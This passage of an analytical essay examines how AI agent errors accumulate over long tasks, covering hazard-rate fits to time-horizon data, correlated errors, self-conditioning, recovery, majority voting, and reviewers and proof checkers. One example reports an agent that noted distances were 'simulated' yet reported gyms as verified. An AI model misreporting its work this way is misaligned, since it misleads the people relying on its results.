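Someone who applied the product rule alone would measure how often the search tool, the model and the technician each made a mistake, then improve whichever made the most. This could make the assistant more dangerous, because a technician who followed instructions more faithfully would also be more likely to follow wrong ones.

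Pan and colleagues would also put superseded procedures in the test documents, make the assistant cite the source of each instruction, and retest whenever the document store changed. They would log every job so that the plant could calculate how many wrong procedures reached technicians per thousand requests. They recommend human confirmation for early uses, but in this example the technician was the person confirming, and he accepted the answer.

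Leveson would begin with the constraint that nobody works from a procedure that is no longer in force, then look for a design that enforces it, such as deleting the old procedure from the search tool when a new one is approved. For the English reactor, she recommended making the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve, instead of calculating how often the accident would happen. The fix for the assistant is just as simple, though the plant would still need Pan and colleagues' records to check whether old copies were getting in some other way.

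Cook would expect some old copies to survive any clean-up, so he would want to know how technicians used to catch them. Perhaps they checked the date printed on the page, which the assistant's summary leaves out. If so, restoring the date would let them catch old copies again. Perrow's principles imply that the plant should loosen the coupling, for instance by having a supervisor compare the steps with the master copy before anyone touches a valve. For a pump seal, that would take a few minutes.

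## Whether errors in long tasks accumulate as the product rule predicts

A task can fail even when nobody makes a mistake, but long tasks also fail because an agent gets a step wrong. Researchers now have enough data on the second kind of failure to test the product rule. In its simplest form, the rule assumes that an agent's hazard rate stays constant throughout a task, that the steps are independent, and that mistakes can't be undone.

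### Whether the hazard rate falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose hazard rate changes with age:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the length of the task in human working time, s stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and k determines how the hazard changes with t. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant when k is 1, as in Ord's original model, rises when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. When k is 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time t doubles.

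Hamilton fitted the curve to each AI model's successes and failures, and to those of the people METR had timed. In every case k was below 1, at around 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. Newer models had much larger values of s but similar values of k, so at every stage they were less likely to fail, but the shape of the decline stayed about the same.

Ord accepted the result in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. However, METR tests its models on largely the same tasks, so a peculiarity of those tasks could shift every estimate of k in the same direction.

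The change matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours. On a 20-hour task, its chance of success is 25% with a constant hazard and 35% with k at 0.6 (0.5 raised to the power 2^0.6). But the 99% horizon shrinks from about 9 minutes to about 30 seconds, because a hazard that falls over time must start higher to give the same success rate at 10 hours.

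METR's curve, the log-logistic, is a third candidate. Hamilton found that it fitted about as well as the Weibull. Each fitted better for seven models, and the log-logistic fitted slightly better overall. The table compares all three curves, using a slope (β) of 1 for METR's.

| Curve with a 50% horizon of 10 hours | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 20 hours | Success at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
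| Constant hazard | 8.7 minutes | 3.2 hours | 25% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 35% | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 6.1 minutes | 2.5 hours | 33% | 9% |

The Weibull and the log-logistic nearly agree at 20 hours but differ by a factor of about twelve at the 99% level. Ord puts the difference between Hamilton's fitted curves at a factor of twenty. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons, which matter for much useful work. A buyer who needs 99% reliability would have to test the agent many times on short tasks, because no curve fitted around the 50% level can determine the 99% horizon.

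Individual estimates of k are also noisy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an unusually long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be close to the human value. Its fitted k was instead similar to that of other agents, and he could not explain why.

### Whether long tasks are longer or harder

Both of Ord's models treat failure as something that happens during a task. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation in which time plays no direct part. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include an especially hard one. Hilton approximates the difficulty of the whole task by that of its hardest subtask.

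To turn this into a formula, he imagines a contest. The task draws n_T random numbers and the AI model draws n_M from the same distribution, and the model succeeds if it has the highest number of all. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so

P(success) = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to the length of the task, this is METR's curve with β equal to 1. An agent then has a one-in-three chance of success on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon and a one-in-eleven chance on a task ten times as long. Chess ratings use similar mathematics, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' strengths.

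If the explanation is right, β should be close to 1 for every model. When Hilton ran METR's code, β ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5, and it was 1.01 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most values were a little below 1, which he attributes to errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. Such errors would flatten the curve, but they would also affect the human results, so they don't by themselves explain why the human value was only 0.56.

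If Hilton is right, a company would do better to find the hardest part of a long job and give it to a person than to check every part equally. But Hilton says that his own explanation leaves out the chance that an agent fails at an easier subtask, and that the constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors. Ord, replying under Hilton's post, suggested that an agent faces subtasks one after another, each with its own chance of success. The product rule would then still apply, with unequal factors, and the hardest subtasks would account for most of the risk.

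Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI depends on human time, without assuming the shape of the relationship. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes and then climbed steadily. Moving an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst who measures risk per human minute will also see the hazard fall between 2 and 30 minutes, however the agent's risk of failure changes during a run.

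### Why a falling hazard need not mean safer runs

A mixture of tasks with different hazards can make the hazard seem to fall even if it is constant in every task, as in Ord's explanation of the human results. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 0.1 an hour and the other half have a hazard of 1.0 an hour. At the start, the average is 0.55. After three hours, 74% of the runs on the safer tasks are still going, compared with 5% on the riskier ones. Almost all the remaining runs are then on the safer tasks, so the average hazard has fallen to 0.16.

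Somebody who doesn't know which kind of task the agent has can still use the falling average, because surviving three hours is good evidence that the task is one of the safer ones. But the average doesn't apply to a task known to be one of the riskier ones, since its hazard is still 1.0 an hour. A manager who stopped checking risky jobs after the first hour, having read that hazards fall as tasks go on, would be making a serious mistake.

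METR's data are a step further from this example because they come from separate tasks of different lengths. To infer from them that the hazard falls as a task proceeds, an analyst must assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that Hamilton's and METR's curves can't establish that the hazard falls within a task. Any Weibull curve with k ≤ 1, or log-logistic curve with β ≤ 1, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. With the right mixture, the same curves could even come from tasks in which the hazard rises. If the Weibull curve fitted across tasks has k = 0.6, k within each task could be anything from 0.6 upwards.

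### What repeated runs add

Repeating the same task can help show whether the hazard changes within a task, which a single run can't. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ per hour. The chance that an agent completes a one-hour task twice is e^(−λ) × e^(−λ), or e^(−2λ), which is also its chance of completing a two-hour task once. The two chances remain equal when averaged over tasks with different values of λ. If the hazard rises within a task, however, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the agent is more likely to succeed in both one-hour runs than in one two-hour run. If the hazard falls, it is less likely to.

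Zhao applied this comparison to METR's two public sets of runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. In the earlier set, pairs of runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the later set, five leading models had enough such pairs, and three of them showed the same result. But when Zhao kept only tasks with measured rather than estimated human completion times, none of the ten leading models in the later set showed a clear rise.

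Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts. Averaged over models, this length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If hazards were constant within tasks, it would be four times shorter.

This doesn't show that agents become more error-prone as they work, because the comparison is valid only if short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty. If longer tasks are also harder per minute, the data would show the same pattern even if agents' error rates didn't change during a run. Zhao accepts that METR's data can't separate the two explanations and proposes giving agents the same task at several lengths. The results also assume that runs of the same task are independent once the task is fixed, which the data can't fully confirm.

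Running an agent repeatedly on the same task also helps show whether it fails through random slips or missing skills. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Agents therefore reliably succeed at some tasks and reliably fail at others, as the missing-skills explanation predicts. Random slips probably matter for some of the remaining 17%. Zhao also reports that a model by Jonas Moss, which accounts for such differences by giving each task its own difficulty, moves the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

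### What correlation between steps does

Attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes because they share the task. The steps of a single run share even more, including the instructions and the agent's notes, so they are unlikely to be independent. This dependence usually makes long tasks less risky than the product rule predicts, though people often assume it makes them riskier.

As with components, ten steps that are each 95% reliable all succeed in 60% of runs if they fail independently and in 95% of runs if they always fail together. Suppose instead that no step ever fails in half the runs, and that each step independently succeeds 90% of the time in the other half. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time on average, but all ten succeed in every run in the first half and 35% of runs in the second, or 67% of runs overall. Correlation concentrates the failures in fewer runs,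 which leaves more runs with none.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report that success falls faster with task length than the product rule predicts, and they attribute this to positive correlation between errors. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, with three attempts per task and two kinds of agent software, for a total of 23,392 runs.

The derivation correctly says that if errors are positively correlated, the number of failed steps varies more from run to run. But it doesn't follow that a perfect run becomes less likely, because more variation around the same average means more runs with many failures and, normally, more runs with none. For ten perfectly correlated steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the formula gives at most a 7% chance that all ten succeed, when the true figure is 95%.

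The data don't support a general claim of faster decline either. Khanal and colleagues treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones, and long tasks as four times as long, and they compare success rates with the matching powers. They give two examples. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% of long ones, and it completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo also fell short of its prediction, on medium tasks. But the same calculation for all ten models gives this:

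| Task length | Human time | Average success | Product-rule prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | up to 5 minutes | 76% | starting point |
| Medium | 5 to 30 minutes | 60% | 62% |
| Long | 30 to 120 minutes | 51% | 46% |
| Very long | at least 120 minutes | 52% | none given |

On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Average success didn't fall between long and very long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with an accelerating decline. A constant hazard per human minute fits much worse. It implies that DeepSeek V3, which completed 92.9% of short tasks, should complete about 17% or less of tasks at least 24 times as long, but the model completed 79.8% of them.

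The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an AI system needs to do it. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, results for document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 between short and very long tasks, while results for software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44. This fits the idea that risk accumulates with each step, although steps may also be harder in one kind of work than in the other.

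As further evidence for correlated errors, the paper reports that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs but 25% of very long ones. Errors carried over from earlier subtasks can't explain those failures, because there were no earlier subtasks. The first part of a very long task may be bigger and harder.

### Errors that make later errors likelier

Khanal and colleagues describe the mechanism in words by saying that a confused agent tends to stay confused. This claim is about what happens after an error, and it needs to be treated separately from correlation at fixed step reliabilities, because if one error makes the next more likely, the average reliability of later steps also falls.

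Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for this effect directly. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan, so a mistake could only come from carrying out the steps. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even if the total was already wrong.

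All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

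Even when their history contained no errors, the models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start. Since the task didn't get harder either, this is direct evidence of a hazard that rises within a run. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 with an error-free history.

Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes in the history increased, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in a likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. LeCun's defenders described the same mechanism with the chess example, and this experiment supports it.

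The same experiment showed that self-conditioning can be avoided. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were as accurate on turn 100 when the history contained only wrong answers as when it contained none. Removing old answers from view also helped ordinary models, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. A separate test measured the longest sum a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, which corresponds to roughly one error per 10,000 steps if errors are independent and never corrected. But adding numbers is far simpler than most work, and an agent that adds correctly may still misjudge what to do next.

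Self-conditioning doesn't change an agent's chance of completing a task without error. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first error and on 20% of steps after that. Its chance of getting 100 steps all right is still 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, because the higher error rate begins only after a mistake. If every error is final, the task has already failed by then, and further errors make no difference. But a tester who averaged accuracy over all 100 steps would get about 92%, and the product rule would then give a success rate of 0.92¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. This badly underestimates the agent, because the rule should be applied to the chance of failure at each step given no failure so far.

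Self-conditioning does its damage when errors are not final, because it makes a flawed run harder to rescue.

### How much recovery changes the result

In Miranda's two-state model, an agent that errs on 1% of steps and has a 20% chance per step of recovering is in a correct state about 95% of the time (0.20/0.21). If errors were final, only 37% of runs would still be correct after 100 steps. The agent gets close to the 95% level within about ten steps and stays there however long the run lasts. This long-run level depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the chance of recovery raises it as much as halving the chance of error. With a 1% chance of recovery, the agent would be in a correct state only half the time.

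Agents do correct some of their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for an early coding agent based on GPT-4, whose edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap may come from the difficulty of the edits rather than from self-conditioning, because an edit that fails once is more likely to be a hard one.

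Wang and colleagues also studied 95 runs that failed because the system didn't recover from an error. The systems used several agents working together, mostly on research questions, and the researchers traced each failure to the earliest fault that led to it. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its effect on the result usually appeared much later. Most faults were bad decisions or invented facts.

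In 68 of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 34 runs, agents later changed their plan or tried another correction. None of these attempts fully removed the mistake, and four removed part of it. Typically, an agent noticed that it was repeating itself and changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the repetition.

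In another example from the paper, an early mistake used up an entire run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Making each of those turns more accurate would have helped only if one of them had led the agent to check who had received the message.

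If errors were rare and equally likely at every step, they would typically occur about halfway through a failed run. A typical position of 18% therefore suggests that the risk is concentrated near the start, which would fit a falling hazard rate. But an agent that loops or waits after an error lengthens the run, which moves the error closer to the beginning in relative terms. The Alex Turner run is an extreme case of this. The early position of errors is therefore only weak evidence about the hazard rate.

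These runs also don't show how often agents recover. Wang and colleagues selected only failed runs, so their sample excludes any run in which an agent made a mistake, corrected it and succeeded. They did find signs of recovery within the failed runs. In 11 cases they placed the fatal fault later than human reviewers had, mostly because the agents had repaired the error that the reviewers picked out. Estimating a recovery rate would require annotating successful runs in the same way.

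The annotations also need checking, because a language model, Claude, made them from written instructions and the researchers have not yet measured how well it agrees with people using the same instructions. Claude's choice of the original fault was within one step of the human reviewers' choice in 59% of comparable runs, although the reviewers were answering a slightly different question.

One finding didn't depend on Claude. The researchers searched the raw records of 58 runs of one system and found that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. These are component failures in the deployed system. A tester who counted every wrong answer as a failed step would attribute them to the agent and overestimate its hazard rate.

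Wang and colleagues add irreversible failure to the recovery model. An agent can be on track, off track or beyond recovery. In their example, an agent that is on track has a 3% chance per step of going off track, and one that is off track has a 5% chance per step of doing something it can't undo. If agents that go off track can never get back, about 11% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance per step of getting back, about 64% do.

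Even then, the number of surviving runs halves about every 150 steps, and only 1% last 1,000 steps. Recovery slows the exponential decline but can't end it when some failures are irreversible. An agent drafting a report can revise a wrong paragraph at any time before delivery, so the model without irreversible failure is nearly accurate for that work. The 5% matters more for an agent that sends payments as it goes, and a company can reduce it by holding each payment for a day, without improving the agent.

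## Whether redundancy and checking make unreliable AI components reliable

Holding payments for a day helps only if somebody finds the wrong ones before the day is over. Engineers have long checked the output of parts they didn't trust and installed spares, like the second guidance system in Carhart's missile. People who build AI systems do the same when they have one model review another's work, or run several agents on the same job and take a vote. These agents and reviewers are components of a deployed system, but designers can also add a vote or a check after every step of a task.

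### Majority voting

When a guidance system stops working, a switch can activate a spare. But a wrong answer from an AI model usually looks much like a right one, so if two copies disagree, nobody knows which to believe. With three copies, the system can choose an answer by majority vote.

Suppose each copy errs with probability p and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

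P(wrong majority) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three copies each err independently 10% of the time, at least two err 2.8% of the time (2.7% for exactly two, plus 0.1% for all three). This slightly overstates the failure rate of a majority vote, because it counts the vote as lost even when two copies give different wrong answers. Voting also needs copies that are right more often than not. If each errs 60% of the time, at least two err about 65% of the time.

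If the three copies always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single copy. If errors instead always occurred in exactly two copies at once, and both gave the same wrong answer, the majority would be wrong 15% of the time, which is worse than using one copy.

Correlated errors help a task that needs every step, but they make a vote less useful, because a vote fails only when errors coincide.

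It also matters when the vote takes place. If three independent copies, each 90% reliable per step, vote after every step, the chance of completing ten steps correctly rises from 35% to 75%. But if each copy does all ten steps and they vote only on the final result, at least two of them are right 28% of the time, which is worse than using one agent.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used step-by-step voting on a very long task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Language models working alone usually solve it with five or six disks and fail beyond that.

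MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent, which receives the general procedure, the current position and the previous move. The agent replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system discards any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often come from confused reasoning. It collects replies until one answer has three more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next agent.

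To see why this works, suppose that a reply is right with probability p and that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. The same holds for every such pair, so

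P(right answer wins) / P(wrong answer wins) = (p / (1 − p))ᵏ

If agents err once in a thousand moves, a system with one agent per move has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. If agents instead vote on each move until one answer leads by three, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by roughly another factor of a thousand, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

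MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This is the best evidence that redundancy can make a long task succeed despite the product rule. The rule still applied, but voting had made each step far more reliable than any single reply.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues put the procedure in the prompt, so no agent had to plan. Each move has one right answer, so a program can compare replies character by character. The next agent needs to know only the position of the disks, so no agent reads a long record of earlier mistakes. An agent sorting out a company's accounts has none of these advantages. In a preliminary experiment in which agents also decided how to split up the work, they solved all the five-digit multiplications they were given and about 95% of the six-digit ones. That is encouraging,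 although multiplication also has a single right answer.

Even in the puzzle, errors were not fully independent. Two separate runs over a sample of 10,000 moves never erred on the same move, but in the full run the first two replies were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding long and badly formatted replies removed some of these cases.

One move took 18 votes to settle. Disk 2 was the top disk on its peg, but some agents mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and proposed putting disk 13 on it. The two wrong answers in the published samples contain this same illegal move and differ only in how they record the resulting position, which split the votes for it. The right answer won. If the agents had preferred one wrong answer to the right one at even a single move, more votes would have made failure more likely.

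### Why separate copies fail together

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without working together, and each program was run on a million test cases. Individually the programs were very reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

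Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had published a theory the year before in which some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one question in ten is hard, and each copy errs on 1% of easy questions and 91% of hard ones, independently of the other copies on any given question. Each copy then errs 10% of the time overall, but at least two of three copies are still wrong 9.8% of the time, because nearly all the errors fall on the same hard questions. Asking a language model the same question again with a different random seed makes its errors independent only in this sense, on a given question.

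When several components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Adding more copies of a component can't remove it. Suppose each copy errs 10% of the time, and a tenth of those errors have a cause that affects every copy at once. Three copies then give a wrong majority 3.3% of the time, and no number of copies can bring that figure below 1%.

### How much language models' errors overlap

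Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured the overlap on simulated jobs in retail and finance, which a program scored. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to a second. When both agents ran the same small model from Mistral, the first failed on 39.4% of 6,000 jobs and the second on 37.2%. Their results give these success rates:

| Outcome | Expected if independent | Observed |
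|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| At least one agent succeeds | 85.4% | 63.7% |

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components that share a model, because the result looks too reassuring. They are right about spares, since a job that needs only one of the two agents does much worse than the product rule predicts. But their own data show that multiplying is too pessimistic for agents that must all succeed, because a job that needs both agents does much better than predicted.

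Part of the overlap could come from the handover, since the second agent may inherit the first one's mistake. But inherited mistakes can't explain the overlap the researchers found when agents did the same job separately, without seeing each other's output. When at least one of two such copies failed, both failed about 84% of the time.

Using a different model for the second agent helped, but not much. In the handover experiment, when both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90% of the jobs that at least one of them failed. The figure fell to 79% when the second agent ran a model from another company and to 74% when it ran a different Mistral model. The 74% is misleadingly low because the second Mistral model failed on many extra jobs by itself. The odds of the second agent failing give a better comparison. When both agents ran the same model, these odds were about 780 times higher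 after the first agent failed than after it succeeded. They were 131 times higher with the other Mistral model and 107 times higher with the other company's model. Changing the company as well as the model made no consistent difference.

The replacement models also differed from the original in ability, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of having different blind spots from the effect of being better or worse at the work. The jobs came from only six generators, so the size of the overlap may not carry over to writing software or doing research. Even with these limits, a second copy of the model was far from an independent backup in this experiment.

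Without the assumption of independence, the components' individual success rates may guarantee nothing about the whole system, since four components that each work 75% of the time might never all work at once. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee by measuring how often the components succeed together. Four copies of one model all succeeded on 53% of 717 jobs. Using only the joint successes of each pair, they could guarantee with 95% confidence that all four would succeed at least 25% of the time. Adding the joint successes of each group of three raised that minimum to 41%.

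### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make much larger claims for voting in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They work at Lyzr, which sells software for building agents. Their system splits a job into small actions, gives each action to five agents, groups similar answers and picks the largest group. If the agents disagree too much, it adds up to eight more. They report that this cuts errors in processing invoices, support tickets and contracts from 5% of actions to 3.4 per million, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma.

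The headline figure of 3.4 errors per million actions appears to be calculated rather than measured. An appendix says the defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which extends the three-copy formula to larger groups and assumes that the copies fail independently. The paper doesn't say how many actions the researchers tested. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 900,000 actions without an error.

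The calculation also has mistakes. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1 error per million, not 3.4. The system doesn't always use 13 agents either, because its written rule accepts any answer that gets at least 60% of the votes. If errors are independent, at least four of the first five agents err on about 30 actions per million. When those agents give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without calling more agents, which could already produce about nine times the claimed error rate.

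Correlation between the agents' errors makes a far bigger difference. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. Their formula treats this as an 8% chance that the agents are all right or all wrong together. Since each agent errs 5% of the time, the formula then allows 0.08 × 0.05, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the headline figure of 3.4. To reach 3.4 per million with 13 agents, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues say voting can tolerate a correlation of 0.99, apparently because of an algebra error.

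Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.4% would still be well worthwhile. But a company that planned for 3.4 errors per million actions would get about a thousand times as many, all on actions where no agent had disagreed.

### Earlier stages and the voter

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested voting on a real pipeline that finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, turns the page into images, and has a model read off the official hazard statements. They gave saved pages for nine substances to three models, ten times each, and combined the answers by majority vote.

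| Who answered | Failed runs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 90 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 | 90 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 90 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, yet it did no better than the best model alone. Adding the other two models would have helped only a company that didn't already know which model was best, by protecting it against choosing the worst. The experiment can't show much about how correlated the models' errors are, because it covered only nine substances and all of Gemini's failures were on one of them.

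The vote's only failure began with a server error that removed Gemini's answer. The rule then required the two remaining models to agree, so the vote failed when Qwen left out a hazard statement. The software that combines the answers is in series with everything else, so if it fails 5% of the time, the system fails at least 5% of the time however good the models are. Tunctürk and colleagues advise developers to test this software as they would any other component, including what it does when a model is unavailable.

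They also point out that copies of the last agent can't correct a mistake they all receive from an earlier stage. They didn't test this, because the saved pages gave every model the right input, but it follows from how the parts are connected. Suppose the maintenance assistant's search tool returns the current procedure 95% of the time, and a model presents that procedure correctly 90% of the time. With one model, the technician gets the right instructions 86% of the time. Taking a majority vote among three independent models raises this to 92%, but even a thousand models could not raise it above 95%.

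Improving the earlier stage can help more. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, replacing the Mistral model with Grok 4.5 as the first agent cut that agent's failure rate from 39% of jobs to 1.7%. The second agent was still the Mistral model, but its failure rate fell from 37% to 6%, presumably because the first agent gave it better work.

### Teams of agents

Adding agents doesn't always add redundancy. If five agents each write one chapter of a report that needs all five, the team is a series system.

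Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks, giving each arrangement the same tools and computing budget. By their measure of how errors spread through the agents' records, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and the system merged their results, but by a factor of only 4.4 when a central agent checked the work before combining it.

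A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) suggests why the central agent helps. Each agent does a different subtask and errs independently, and the result is wrong if any error survives. If errors are rare, a central agent that catches three-quarters of them makes the result wrong about a quarter as often, which is close to the ratio of 4.4 to 17.2. But the model can't explain the figures themselves, because in it a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent. A factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents, so Kim and colleagues were probably measuring something other than how often the final result was wrong.

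Their results for finished tasks are easier to interpret. Teams with a central agent did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to be a poor choice when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Checking improves results only when the errors it catches outweigh what the agents lose by passing work to each other.

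### When a checker helps

A checker needs to catch the errors the producer makes and let correct work through. Suppose an agent gets 10% of invoices wrong, and a checker catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 5% of the correct invoices. Of 1,000 invoices, 100 are wrong, and the checker misses 20 of them. It also rejects 45 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 875 accepted invoices, of which 2.3% are wrong, and 125 rejected invoices for a person to review.

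If the agent improves and gets only 1% of invoices wrong, the same checker catches 8 of the 10 errors in 1,000 invoices but also rejects about 50 correct ones, so roughly six out of seven alarms are false. The clerk who handles the alarms may reasonably start approving the rejected invoices without checking them. A checker that was worth having at first can therefore become a nuisance as the agent improves, unless its false alarms become rarer too.

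The 80% has to be measured on this agent's errors. A reviewer might find 80% of the mistakes that people make in invoices but very few of those made by another copy of itself. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' handover experiment, the second copy succeeded on only 8% of the jobs that the first had failed. A copy asked to review errors might catch more than 8% of them, because two agents can fail in different ways and checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, it is easier to confirm that two numbers multiply to 8,633 than to find them. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test a reviewer on real mistakes made by the agent it will review.

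New information can help a reviewer more than a second opinion on what it already has. Pan and colleagues cite a result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that a chain of agents with no new information from outside cannot outperform one ideal decision-maker who has all the agents' information. Real models are far from ideal, so a second look may still find errors. But a reviewer that opens the original invoice, runs the program or telephones the supplier can find errors that rereading would not reveal.

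### Proof checkers and second models

A formal proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a mathematical proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. It doesn't learn from examples, so there is no reason to expect it to miss the same errors as a language model. Unless it has a bug, it rejects every invalid proof written in its formal language and accepts every valid one.

A proof checker lets an unreliable model make up for failed attempts by retrying. Suppose a model's attempts at a hard proof succeed independently 1% of the time. If it keeps trying until one passes the checker, it has a 95% chance of finding a valid proof within 300 attempts. With the checker, the attempts work as true spares, because only one of them has to be right.

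If a second language model replaces the proof checker, it might accept every valid proof but also 5% of invalid ones. In 1,000 attempts, about 10 proofs are valid, and the model accepts all of them along with about 50 invalid ones. Retrying until a proof passes would therefore return an invalid proof about five times out of six, even though the model rejects 95% of invalid proofs.

Less formal checks can have some of the same strength. A few lines of code could have rejected the illegal move that kept MAKER voting for 18 rounds, because the puzzle's rules forbid putting disk 13 on disk 2. No such program can tell whether a summary leaves out the most important point. For that task, a second model may be the best available checker after a person.

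Even a perfect proof checker checks only the statement it is given. Suppose a company wants proof that its software never pays the same bill twice, but the formal statement is that the software never pays the same invoice number twice. The checker can correctly accept a proof of that statement, and the software can still pay a bill twice if the supplier reissues it under a new number.

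## Whether the consequences of AI errors are graded or all-or-nothing

If an AI system pays a bill twice, the supplier may return the extra money within a week, or may go bankrupt first. The same error can have different consequences depending on the deployed system and the people around it, so small errors don't always have small consequences.

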